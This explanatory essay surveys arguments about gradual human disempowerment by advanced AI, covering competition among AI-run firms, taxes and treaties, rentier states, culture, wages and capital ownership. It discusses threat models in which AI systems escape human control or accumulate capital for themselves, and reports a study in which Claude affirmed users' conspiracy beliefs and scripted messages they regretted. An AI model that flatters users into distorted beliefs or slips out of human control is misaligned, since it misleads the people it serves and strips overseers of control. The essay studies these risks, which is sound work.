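Critch answered that the disadvantage could be large early in the transition, even if it became tiny later. In the example, the second group loses most of its share early, while $15 is still a large part of its income. He also thought that many parties could agree more easily on simple goals, such as maximising production, than on complicated human values. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* lists related advantages, including that AI systems and institutions are easier to build for goals that people can easily check.

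Christiano asked for a concrete example of such cooperation. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so selection should remove the generous firm. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both benefited, but loyal companies could make the same deal. Critch never estimated the size of the advantage, so it is hard to know whether human-minded owners would have centuries or only a few years.

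In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) is sure that human labour won't be competitive in the long run, but he points out that human values might be. A parent doesn't need to be good at fighting to protect the children she loves, because she can hire a security guard. Similarly, AI systems could do all the work while humans decided what it was for.

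The hope that human values can keep their influence under competition depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that people with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use to gain influence, then use that influence differently. Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt it. Good people may refuse to lie or steal, they may have to protect fragile human bodies, and they may pause to consider whether they are acting rightly while less reflective rivals keep competing.

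He also distinguishes an arms race from a contest with what he calls "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources. Both sides in an arms race would prefer to spend less, so an agreement helps both. Locusts have no reason to agree to grow more slowly, so others would have to prevent anyone from creating them or keep them from becoming powerful.

Locusts could include AI systems that are perfectly loyal to people who care only about growth. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch expects 1–10% of humans to go along with industries that no longer need people, and to become increasingly powerful. This scenario fits the assumption of intent alignment better than the production web does, because the AI systems could do exactly what their owners wanted. But the other 90% or more would have strong reason to resist, and at the start they would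 presumably own most of the capital and control most governments.

Critch has also become much more pessimistic. In the 2021 discussion he gave at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humans died out. The 2024 essay implies about a 55% chance of extinction, most likely through industries that can sustain an economy without people. He assigns four-fifths of that probability to 2030 to 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. These are personal judgements, and neither the story nor the equation yields such precise figures.

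In *Earth A Status Report*, Hanson accepts that evolution will continue to change his descendants, "including as needed their values". He and Critch could therefore agree that competition will reshape civilisation but disagree about whether humans would survive it, or whether it would be a tragedy if their successors wanted different things.

### What would taxes, liability or treaties have to achieve?

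A policy that makes dropping human control slightly less profitable only delays the decline of supervised firms. Halving the growth gap from 2 points to 1 doubles the time it takes for these firms to fall to 12% of the market, from 100 years to 200. To stop the decline, a policy has to close the whole gap and keep it closed as AI improves and human supervision becomes relatively slower.

Liability could do this for harms that courts can trace. In the pollution example, a firm that had to pay the full $100 of damage wouldn't pollute to earn $10. Hanson favours wider liability and perhaps compulsory insurance. But courts struggle when thousands of firms each contribute a little to a harm, and no firm could pay for a disaster that destroyed the economy. Insurers would have to charge for that risk in advance, which would require an estimate of it.

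Any levy also has to cover almost everyone. Suppose a levy cancels the 2-point gap everywhere except in one country, where unsupervised firms start with 5% of the world market. Those firms would hold 28% of the market after 100 years and 74% after 200. With a 20-point gap, they would reach those shares after 10 and 20 years. This assumes that no other firms move there, but in the variant where governments demand reports, Critch expects firms to move and governments to compete for them by loosening their rules.

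Christiano thought a shift of business towards low-tax countries would be slow, and that far more wealth typically changes hands through war. Large markets can also put pressure on countries that stay out. The European Union has adopted a charge on carbon-intensive imports such as steel and cement, so that foreign producers can't gain by avoiding its carbon price. Governments could similarly charge for imports made without human supervision if they could verify how factories operated. But such a charge only works on companies that need to sell abroad, and a mature production web wouldn't need outside customers, so governments would have to introduce the charge early.

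A treaty between major powers would have to cover armies as well as companies, and each side would need a way to check that the other still had humans in command. It would also have to deal with changes too small to cause alarm. Critch expected the shift away from human control to come through a series of advantages, each too slight to make leaders negotiate. Governments could prepare by agreeing on what to measure, such as how much of each country's industry could keep running without people.

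Strong controls also carry dangers. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, but he warns that trying to impose them could produce a totalitarian government, or a stagnant world in which those in power suppress anything new. A levy on unsupervised firms is much milder than a worldwide ban on certain kinds of AI, but it may not restrain owners who want growth above all else.

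Critch now favours building up industries that care specifically for humans, such as healthcare. If these industries gain enough from AI over the next few years, powerful companies will have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and well. That might reduce the growth gap without a world authority. But a hospital company's influence depends on patients who can pay or a government that pays for them. Levies and treaties need governments that still want to protect people, and that is less certain once states no longer depend on their citizens' work and taxes.

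## Would states and cultures still serve people whose work they no longer need?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that governments would keep protecting people they no longer needed. They argue that institutions have served people fairly well because institutions couldn't run without them. Firms depended on workers, rulers on taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas on people to believe them and pass them on. If machines do all of this better and more cheaply, firms and states can keep growing whether or not people benefit, even if no AI system seeks power.

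David Duvenaud, one of the six authors, applied the argument to democracy when he spoke to Wiblin. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He thinks democracy spread through competition rather than moral progress, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power got better armies and more productive economies.

States and elites don't always serve the people whose work they need. Plantation owners needed their slaves but denied them freedom. In Kuwait, foreigners make up about two-thirds of the residents and do most of the work outside government offices, but they have almost no political rights. The citizens live well, although the economy needs their work much less. Being useful seems to protect people only when they can withhold what they provide, by striking, emigrating or refusing to pay taxes. The argument that states would stop serving people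 they no longer need is therefore stronger as a claim about bargaining power, because workers gain no leverage from threatening to stop work if machines can replace them the same day.

EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) notes that the paper gives no probability or timetable for the scenario it describes. How likely that scenario is depends on how much influence people would keep once nobody needed their work.

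### Workers

A job gives people an income, which they can use as customers to influence what firms produce, and it gives them labor they can withhold. Kulveit and colleagues expect that firms that delegate well to AI will gain on their rivals, while workers will lose pay and bargaining power.

The evidence from workplaces so far is much milder. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) report on how more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing experimented with generative AI. According to MIT Sloan, they interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025. Where companies used the tools, workers tended to move from doing a task to supervising it. Some customer service staff, for example, now oversee a chatbot's conversations instead of talking to customers. Machinists made a similar shift when computers began to control their mills.

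The study found no consistent effect on skills. Some tools helped novices do work that used to take experience, while others required as much expertise as before, or more. Supervising machines can be a good job or a bad one. People who run nuclear plants earn well and find the work interesting, while those who run automated factory equipment often earn less. Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have a lot of freedom over which kind of job they create.

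None of this shows that workers have lost influence. A firm still needs its supervisors, and they can still quit. The employers' freedom also counts against the idea that technology is forcing companies' decisions. But this freedom belongs to employers rather than workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove it once AI can do far more than it could in 2023 to 2025, which a study of early trials can't confirm or rule out.

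Supervision may also become a formality. In an August 2026 paper described by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention. Long reliance on automation may also erode the skills they need to supervise it. The firm would then still employ a human, but that person would no longer affect what the firm does.

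### Taxpayers and the oil-state comparison

When Charles I of England needed money for a war against the Scots in 1640, he had to recall Parliament after ruling without it for eleven years. Rulers who need taxes have to bargain with taxpayers. Moore's *Revenue, State Formation and Quality of Governance* sets out the general claim that rulers' dependence on taxes, representative government and success in war strengthened one another.

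Other research looks at governments that don't have to bargain. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Vicious Cycles* describes a study in which autocracy was by far most strongly associated with how governments raised revenue, and had little to do with population size or the complexity of the government. Governments that relied heavily on resources they controlled from outside the local economy were much more likely to concentrate power in a ruler or a narrow elite.

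Oil states are the usual modern example. A 2008 Carnegie Endowment article traces the term "rentier state" to the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy, who introduced it in 1970 for states that live on unearned income from natural resources instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, predicting that a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits will have little incentive to give its citizens a say. Income tax and social security contributions bring in roughly half of tax revenue in rich countries, and most of that comes from wages.

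Researchers disagree about whether oil has this effect. In a 2011 paper, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some of them back to the nineteenth century, instead of comparing oil states with other countries. They found that more income from oil and minerals didn't make a country less democratic, and argued that the oil states were mostly autocratic for other reasons. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the same data do show an effect after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep the profits.

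Kuwait shows how hard it is to judge the theory from single cases. The Carnegie Endowment article cited it as an exception because its politics looked much livelier than the theory predicts, even as the state grew more dependent on oil. In 2024, however, the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

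So if oil has an effect, it probably does more to keep autocrats in power than to bring down established democracies. This is somewhat reassuring for countries that already have strong elections and courts.

Oil states offer only limited reassurance, because they still need police officers who will follow orders, as well as engineers and doctors, even if they hire many of them from abroad. A state with automated police and administration might need hardly anyone.

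AI profits also differ from oil revenue because they come from companies with owners, data centres and power supplies, and some of those companies could move. A government that depended on taxing them would have to bargain with the owners, much as Charles I had to bargain with the landowners in Parliament. This would help the owners, though perhaps not the public. The history of taxation therefore gives more reason to expect rule by AI's owners than a state accountable to nobody.

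### Myerson's educated middle class

People could lose political influence well before AI replaces everyone. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026) distinguishes "networkers", who could work from home over the internet during the Covid pandemic, from "caretakers", who had to go out and look after things in person. Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics, thinks networkers are especially at risk from AI. They take in digital information, apply what they know and send out more digital information, and developers can train AI on examples of that work.

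Motors replaced human muscles, but electric communication carried information that only human brains could use, so in the twentieth century a growing share of people earned a living processing information for large organisations. Myerson suggests this highly literate middle class may have helped democracy spread around the world. AI could instead send people back to caretaking jobs. By making administration cheaper, it could also lead to larger companies and government departments with fewer people directing them.

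Myerson expects education to suffer too. A firm may prefer to invest in machines rather than in its employees' skills, because an employee who learns a new skill can demand higher pay when other employers compete for her. If AI also lowers the pay for human intelligence, people have less reason to study. He suggests a tax on AI to subsidise human education. He also wants countries to strengthen the local foundations of their political institutions.

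In Myerson's account, the economy still needs caretakers, and nurses and electricians could still strike, but they wouldn't be in the offices where large organisations make decisions. This makes his account more plausible in the near term than one in which nobody's work matters, although capable robots would remove the caretakers' protection too.

The link between the middle class and democracy is the shakiest part of the argument. India became a democratic republic in 1950, when fewer than one in five of its people could read, and Germany had a large educated middle class when its democracy collapsed in 1933. An educated population might still help democracies last even if it doesn't create them, in which case losing one would be worth worrying about. Myerson calls all current predictions about AI's social impact informed speculation.

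### What keeps a culture good for people?

Tom Davidson disagrees with much of the gradual disempowerment argument but finds its point about culture great. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids its members to have children, shrank from several thousand members in nineteenth-century America to almost none today. If machines did all the work and spread the ideas, a culture could flourish however badly it served its people.

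Davidson doubts that culture would stop serving people as long as humans have far more money than AI systems do. He argues that people would stop paying for AI-made culture that harmed them, provided they could see the harm. Kulveit replies that Davidson assumes people's wants are fixed, when culture largely creates them. He cites anonymous accounts that influence right-wing political debate in the United States, though the people who run them live in India and Pakistan and have very little money.

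Davidson answered that humans would still own the AI systems that produced the culture. Duvenaud wasn't reassured, because humans already own the companies that produce clickbait. A firm that competes for attention will publish whatever attracts readers, even if none of its shareholders would choose to read it.

Another participant in the debate was more hopeful. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire even though he mocked people like them, perhaps because hardly any writer on their own side was as funny. Advanced AI, the participant argued, would end that shortage of funny writing. Even if groups that favour human interests paid for only 1% of new material, it might be about as entertaining as the other 99%, and people could choose the side they preferred.

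This works only if people tend to prefer what is good for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on that in *Who's in Charge?*, which analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really her own, or act against her values. Losing a skill didn't count by itself, because someone who has GPS and can no longer steer by the stars is no less able to live as she wants. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

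| What the conversation showed | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | about 0.3% | 300 |

The team found no clear case of a user adopting a moral judgement that wasn't their own, though such a change would be hard to spot in a single conversation. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for around 40% of use.

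In some conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed a conspiracy was following them. In others, it wrote out full romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users who sent such messages regretted it immediately, and a typical comment was "it wasn't me".

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, since the mix of users giving feedback may have changed.

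Users gave these worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which is the finding that bears most on the Voltaire argument. Developers use human feedback in training, so they could select for advice that people like now and regret later. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model trained to rate answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

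The study doesn't compare its rates with those of other influences. Friends, horoscopes and talk radio also confirm false beliefs and tell people to leave their partners, perhaps more often than Claude does. The study covers only one company's product, and it looks at each conversation separately, so it misses people who regretted the advice but never came back to say so. The AI ratings were within one step of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a loose test on a four-step scale. The study is reasonable evidence that approval can reward bad influence, but very weak evidence about where a whole culture is heading.

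### Would losses in one area spread to the others?

Kulveit and colleagues think people would struggle to use their strength in one area to defend themselves in another. Companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of that money on changing laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more people. EconoTimes notes that their paper compares this to the tobacco industry, whose wealth bought it influence over politics and culture.

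Davidson asked why the feedback wouldn't run the other way. People start out with votes, money and a culture that mostly favors them, so they could use their strength in one area to repair damage in another. A government that answered to voters could, for instance, tax AI and give them the proceeds.

An example with made-up numbers shows how both could be right. People have a separate influence score, from 0 to 100, in the economy, the state and culture. Half of each score reflects how much that area needs people, and the other half is the average of their scores in the other two areas. The table shows where the scores settle.

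| Areas that still need people | Economy | State | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| State and culture | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Culture only | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only the economy stops needing people, their influence there falls to 40. Without help from the state and culture it would fall to 0, so this result supports Davidson. But people also lose 20 points of influence in both the state and culture, even though both still need people as much as before. When the state stops needing people too, their influence in the economy halves.

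The last row falls to zero only because people in the example have no source of influence except being useful. If elections instead kept their full force in a state that no longer needed anyone, people would keep 60 points in the state and 20 in each of the other areas. Much of the disagreement is about whether votes, property and loyalty would still give people influence once they were no longer useful.

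Another *Gradual Disempowerment* author told Davidson that his main fear was that the idea of handing as much power as possible to AI, as quickly as possible, would win. He was less worried that people would go without a basic income. Davidson accepted that ordinary competition could spread this idea, but thought the danger would then come from handing power to misaligned AI systems.

### All humans, or all but a few?

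Davidson's main objection is that the story is convincing only if AI is misaligned or a few humans take power from the rest. If AI systems do what their owners and users want, some people must still be getting what they want.

Shareholders are a useful test of whether institutions serve people whose work they don't need. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one side pointed out that investors have little idea what their companies are doing, and many chief executives don't understand most of it either. A reader agreed but noted that companies still mostly act in their shareholders' interests. Like Christiano, he expected the profits of AI-run companies to reach their human owners, which would concentrate power without taking it away from humanity.

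Kulveit replied that the people nominally in charge may have very little real power. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century, when the king had a lot of say over the money and could spend it himself. Today the king has little say over the money and can't spend it himself. Kulveit thinks large organisations already work partly like this, in that their leaders serve the institution more than it serves them.

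He then put a dilemma to Davidson about AI systems in government. If they are loyal to the American state as an institution, officials will end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they are loyal to the president personally, the republic turns into a dictatorship, and he expects citizens and the rest of the state to fight that.

Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals. He also thought that systems loyal to the state should pursue its official purposes, which include protecting its people. That seems right if the systems are loyal to the state's constitution, but the argument is less reassuring if developers train them on how agencies actually behave, because agencies often protect their budgets and procedures first.

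The royal example is also less gentle than Kulveit makes it sound. As one commenter objected, English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649 and drove out James II in 1688, and later monarchs gave up what remained with those examples in mind. An equivalent story about AI would start with violent takeovers in some countries, which is much closer to the older fears that gradual disempowerment was meant to replace. The example also differs from the AI case because kings lost their power to other humans.

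Whether a few people remain in control or nobody does may matter less to most people than the argument suggests. If a few thousand owners and officials controlled all the AI systems, everyone else would still have lost their influence. The difference does affect whether humanity survives, since human rulers would probably want other humans around. It also affects the remedy, because antitrust law and limits on executive power can restrain a small group of people but do little about an institution that nobody controls.

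### Would honest advisers prevent it?

Shulman's response to the production web scenario was that honest AI advisers would warn leaders in time, and that argument applies here too. Davidson adds that humans would have a strong reason to keep their power and could watch events as they happened. He finds it puzzling that presidents and chief executives would fail to coordinate once they understood what was happening.

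Duvenaud agreed that truthful advisers might be enough to prevent such failures, but he doesn't expect leaders to listen, since they regularly appoint bad advisers now. One of his co-authors suggested that a leader might understand the consequences and still accept a bargain in which he stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI then does as it pleases. Rivals would feel pressure to accept similar bargains to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to split the gains, and no split is obviously correct.

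Davidson answered that such an AI would be misaligned, because a loyal one could keep representing the leader's interests after the handover. His opponent thought a loyal AI might be noticeably less capable, so people under competitive pressure would choose the other kind even if both were available. They disagree about how much capability safe AI would sacrifice, which nobody yet knows.

Davidson conceded that while advisers would surely warn their users about a course of action that would kill everyone, they might say much less about one that left people comfortable but with a far smaller role in the future than they could have had. Honest advice therefore protects better against absolute than relative disempowerment.

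Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the change directly by tracking AI's share of economic output, its role in major company decisions, the amount of culture it produces and its use in making policy and law. They haven't settled what level of any of these should trigger a response. A warning also helps only if people can still act on it, so it would have to come while employers, tax collectors and generals still needed the public's cooperation.

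### Would people put up with it?

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a public that mostly lets this happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises that assumption. He argues that gradual accounts include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out the strikes, protests and new laws that have usually accompanied disruptive technology.

He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm workers destroyed threshing machines. AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those workers were. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point when expectations about advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives. The reaction wouldn't all be hostile, because people whose living depended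 on AI companies would probably defend them.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government can control how companies deploy AI. Some countries might therefore keep people involved for much longer. Whether they could keep doing so under competition from other countries would depend on how far they fell behind.

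He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say too little about conflict. As he reads them, they assume that AI-equipped security forces would keep any revolution under control. That is a large assumption, because rulers have often lost power when their own forces refused to act. In August 1991, Soviet commanders declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Automated forces would remove this risk for rulers, but only after a government had built them and come to trust them.

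Not all of his examples support his position, though. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. Hollywood's writers struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, because the studios couldn't yet make films and television without them.

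## Would property and law protect humans who no longer earn wages?

People whose work nobody needs can't win by striking, as Hollywood's writers did, but they may still own things, and economists who are optimistic about AI expect ownership to protect them. Humans will begin the transition owning nearly all of the world's land, buildings, machines and company shares. If machines then do the work, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and people could live on it much as pensioners live on their savings. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that money would remain important, because even a very rich economy has a finite amount to share out, and parties that trade need prices.

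Owning property helps people only if others don't take it. The usual answer to this concern is that almost everyone already depends on others for that protection. Any one person is far weaker than the other eight billion combined. A retired widow couldn't defend her savings against a few healthy young men, but courts and police keep her safe. Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post that people should care more about sharing laws with intelligent machines than about sharing values with them. AI systems that held wealth would have reason to seek protection from one another, and the same rules could protect humans.

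### Why gains from trade don't guarantee a living wage

Comparative advantage also gives economists a well-known reason to expect that people would still find paid work even if machines were better at everything. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less than others do by performing it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost billings, so she is better off paying Betty $300, even though Betty takes twice as long.

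The same can happen between a person and a machine. Suppose a rack of AI chips can do 100 units of research or 50 repairs in a day, and a human can do 1 unit of research or 5 repairs. In the time each takes to do one repair, the rack could do 2 units of research and the human only 0.2. If the human does 5 repairs in exchange for 5 units of research, she gets five times the research she could have done alone. Her repairs save the rack a tenth of a day, enough for 10 units of research, so its owner gains 5 units after giving her 5. However good the rack becomes, both sides can gain from trade on some terms, unless it is better at every task by exactly the same factor.

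But the principle doesn't determine how much the human earns. Nobody will pay her more than it costs to rent a tenth of a rack for the day. If a rack rents for $800 a day, her pay can't exceed $80. Suppose the rent halves every year while her food and shelter still cost $5 a day.

| Years from now | Most that anyone will pay for a day's work | Left over after $5 for food and shelter |
|---|---|---|
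| 0 | $80 | $75 |
| 1 | $40 | $35 |
| 2 | $20 | $15 |
| 3 | $10 | $5 |
| 4 | $5 | $0 |
| 5 | $2.50 | −$2.50 |

After four years, the most the worker can earn has fallen to the cost of keeping her alive. From then on, she still has a comparative advantage in repairs and is still better off working than not, but she can't live on the pay. Similarly, horses could still pull carts, but for most jobs a tractor or lorry became cheaper than the animal's feed and care. The number of horses and mules in the United States therefore fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

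Salib and Goldstein, following the economist Noah Smith, argue that human wages might not keep falling, because AI systems could always have something more valuable to do with extra computing power. They imagine an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. It might pay humans to look after its servers rather than divert chips to the job, however well it could do the job itself. That would keep human wages up for as long as chips stayed scarce. But computing has been getting cheaper for decades even as demand for it soared, so it seems risky to count on chips staying expensive permanently.

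### Wages after full automation

In the example, the human can always earn up to 10 units of research a day, whatever a rack costs in dollars. Her pay falls only relative to things like food, which don't get cheaper along with computing, so the effect on people depends a lot on what they need to buy.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, models an economy where AI can do every job with enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and advancing science, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, so AI eventually takes part in all of it. Humans may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because they do it for less than the computing power would cost.

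Leaving supplementary work aside, total output in his model settles at

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. Workers as a group earn A × H. As Q grows, output grows with it, but A × H stays where it is.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher estimate for the brain, eight billion people would contribute less than one part in 10²⁶ of total computation, and their share of income could be no larger.

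Yet total wages in the model never fall below what they were before AI. Any representative group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what people produce now, so their wages can't fall below that. This result is much better for workers than the $80 example because Restrepo assumes that the computing power needed for each job settles at a fixed level above zero, and that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources.

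He acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs something like land, because the zone without AI would have to match what the AI economy was willing to pay for it. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AI could also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if wages fell, the combined income from wages and land would still rise. But a farm labourer who owns no land would receive only the lower wages.

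The result also applies to workers as a group, so individuals can lose badly. If computing power limits automation, wages change gradually and their total keeps rising. If a lack of better algorithms limits it instead, firms automate each task as soon as they can, and a group of workers takes a sudden pay cut when the last task that only they could do is automated.

### Would people pay extra for human work?

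Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch. Some people doubt that, because part of the point of a concert is that humans are playing. Philip Trammell, an economist, takes this seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins with a consumer whose satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is her supply of machine-made goods and L her supply of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can give her up to 10 points of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1. But she gets tired of machine-made goods as they pile up, while human labour stays scarce. If there is one unit of labour per person, labour takes 12% of spending when each person has 2 units of machine-made goods, 52% when each has 5, and 99% when each has 10. A very mild liking for human work could in principle bring nearly all income back to workers.

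Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, partly because people have limited time. Most people wouldn't go back to travelling by horse even if the ride were free, and a human performance could likewise lose its audience to something far more absorbing. Other things, such as natural beaches, will also stay scarce. In contests such as wars and lawsuits, each side wants more than its rival, however much both have.

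His main reason is that inventors keep finding new things for people to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Today, people spend only a tiny share of their money on singers. Original Coca-Cola fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, largely because other companies kept inventing new drinks.

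The Coke comparison somewhat understates demand for human work, since many people care who is singing but hardly anyone cares who bottled a drink. Trammell grants that people may always pay to watch Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen. But money spent on a few stars does little for everyone else, and wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of national output. He concludes that demand for human-made goods will probably slow the fall in labour's share without reversing it. He says much less about absolute wages, which he thinks could rise but could also fall to zero.

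### The labour share and the owners of capital

Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of American gross domestic income. Trammell and Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the share of income going to owners of capital has historically ranged from 20% to 40% in rich countries, and recently reached 44% in American business outside farming.

These figures can't show whether that rise is the start of a collapse in labour's share. Humans still do most of the work that machines can't, so labour's share should still be large whether or not it is about to fall to nothing. Labour's share is also a poor guide to living standards. In Restrepo's model, workers end up with almost none of the income but higher total pay than before. The half of income that doesn't go to employees still goes to humans, directly or through their governments, so the figures can't show whether people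 without wages would be safe.

Trammell and Patel argue that in the past, inequality couldn't keep growing indefinitely just because the rich saved, since extra tools are little use without extra workers to use them. More machines made each machine less valuable and each worker more valuable. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit on inequality, they argue, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

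Owning capital would then matter a great deal, but many people own almost none. To draw $5 a day from savings that return 5% a year, a person would need $36,500. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all or owe more than they own. The richest 1% hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. Poorer families often hold their wealth in a house, and an ageing house near Kansas City, for example, can't be used to build robots.

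The savings of the rich would probably also grow faster, since some of the best investments are open only to large investors. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines and employ underused workers to operate them.

So although humans collectively own the capital, many people own little or none of it. Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital that rises with wealth. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates their claim that labour's share will fall to zero from their claim that such a tax is essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. The tax would have to be global because capital could move so fast. If one of two equal countries raised its tax and investors sent all new investment to the other, Trammell and Patel calculate that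 the second country would have twice as much capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at 100%. A separate worry is that governments might stop redistributing to people they no longer needed.

### Can owners keep up with firms that don't exist yet?

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that AI would freeze today's distribution of wealth. Everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone's savings would grow at the same rate, and nobody could get ahead by working or starting a business. That would be grim for people with no savings, but humans would still own the capital.

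In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks the owners would lose their share anyway. He compares them to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed huge investments, so they seemed perfectly placed to benefit. Within a century or two they had become a minor force, in many countries without violence.

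Millidge's explanation is mostly that landlords understood farmland but couldn't judge what a factory would earn. They knew what their tenants could afford and took nearly all of it as rent. Industrialists could judge a factory's earnings, so they kept much of the profit and reinvested it. Today's owners would have the landlords' problem if AIs ran their companies and knew far more than they did.

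An index fund spares investors from having to pick winners, but it buys only companies that already exist and sell shares to the public. In an economic revolution, much of the growth comes from companies that don't yet exist. Suppose that each year new firms account for 5% of the value of all companies, and that a fund owns every company today but never buys new ones. After 50 years it owns about 8% of the total. A fund that buys shares when new firms go public does better, but still misses whatever they gained beforehand. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for firms to go public and for small investors to pool their money.

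Millidge adds that if owners lose even 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, the loss compounds, much as agency rents did in the earlier wealth-share calculation. Their share halves after 69 rounds. If the economy doubles once per round, that would take about a thousand years at today's pace, but less than six years if the economy doubled every month, as Hanson thinks it might after the transition.

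One commenter on the essay's version on the forum LessWrong, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that kept their wealth and leaves out those that lost everything to conquest, revolution or land reform. Both points seem right. The Grosvenor family owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia and is still one of the richest in Britain, but most noble families didn't own land in what became central London.

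Another commenter made the better objection that if AI systems were reliably loyal, human owners would resemble aristocrats who held 90% of the land and also had 90% of the industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. The owners would then benefit from the newcomers' superior knowledge.

Millidge disagrees with Trammell and Patel mainly about who the new entrepreneurs will be. Trammell and Patel describe them as capital that people own and leave to their children, so a brilliant AI founder makes its owner rich. Millidge imagines AI systems that trade and save for themselves. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* sided with Millidge and predicted that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero. If humans still own the AI founders, even indirectly, most of Millidge's argument becomes one about which humans get rich. Even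 if humans don't own them, Millidge expects people to live much better than they do now.

### The price of land and energy

Keeping everyone alive would be cheap in a rich enough economy. At $5 a day each, supporting eight billion people would cost about $15 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of what the world now produces. If output grew sixteenfold, the same sum would be less than 1% of it. But the price of what people need might rise too.

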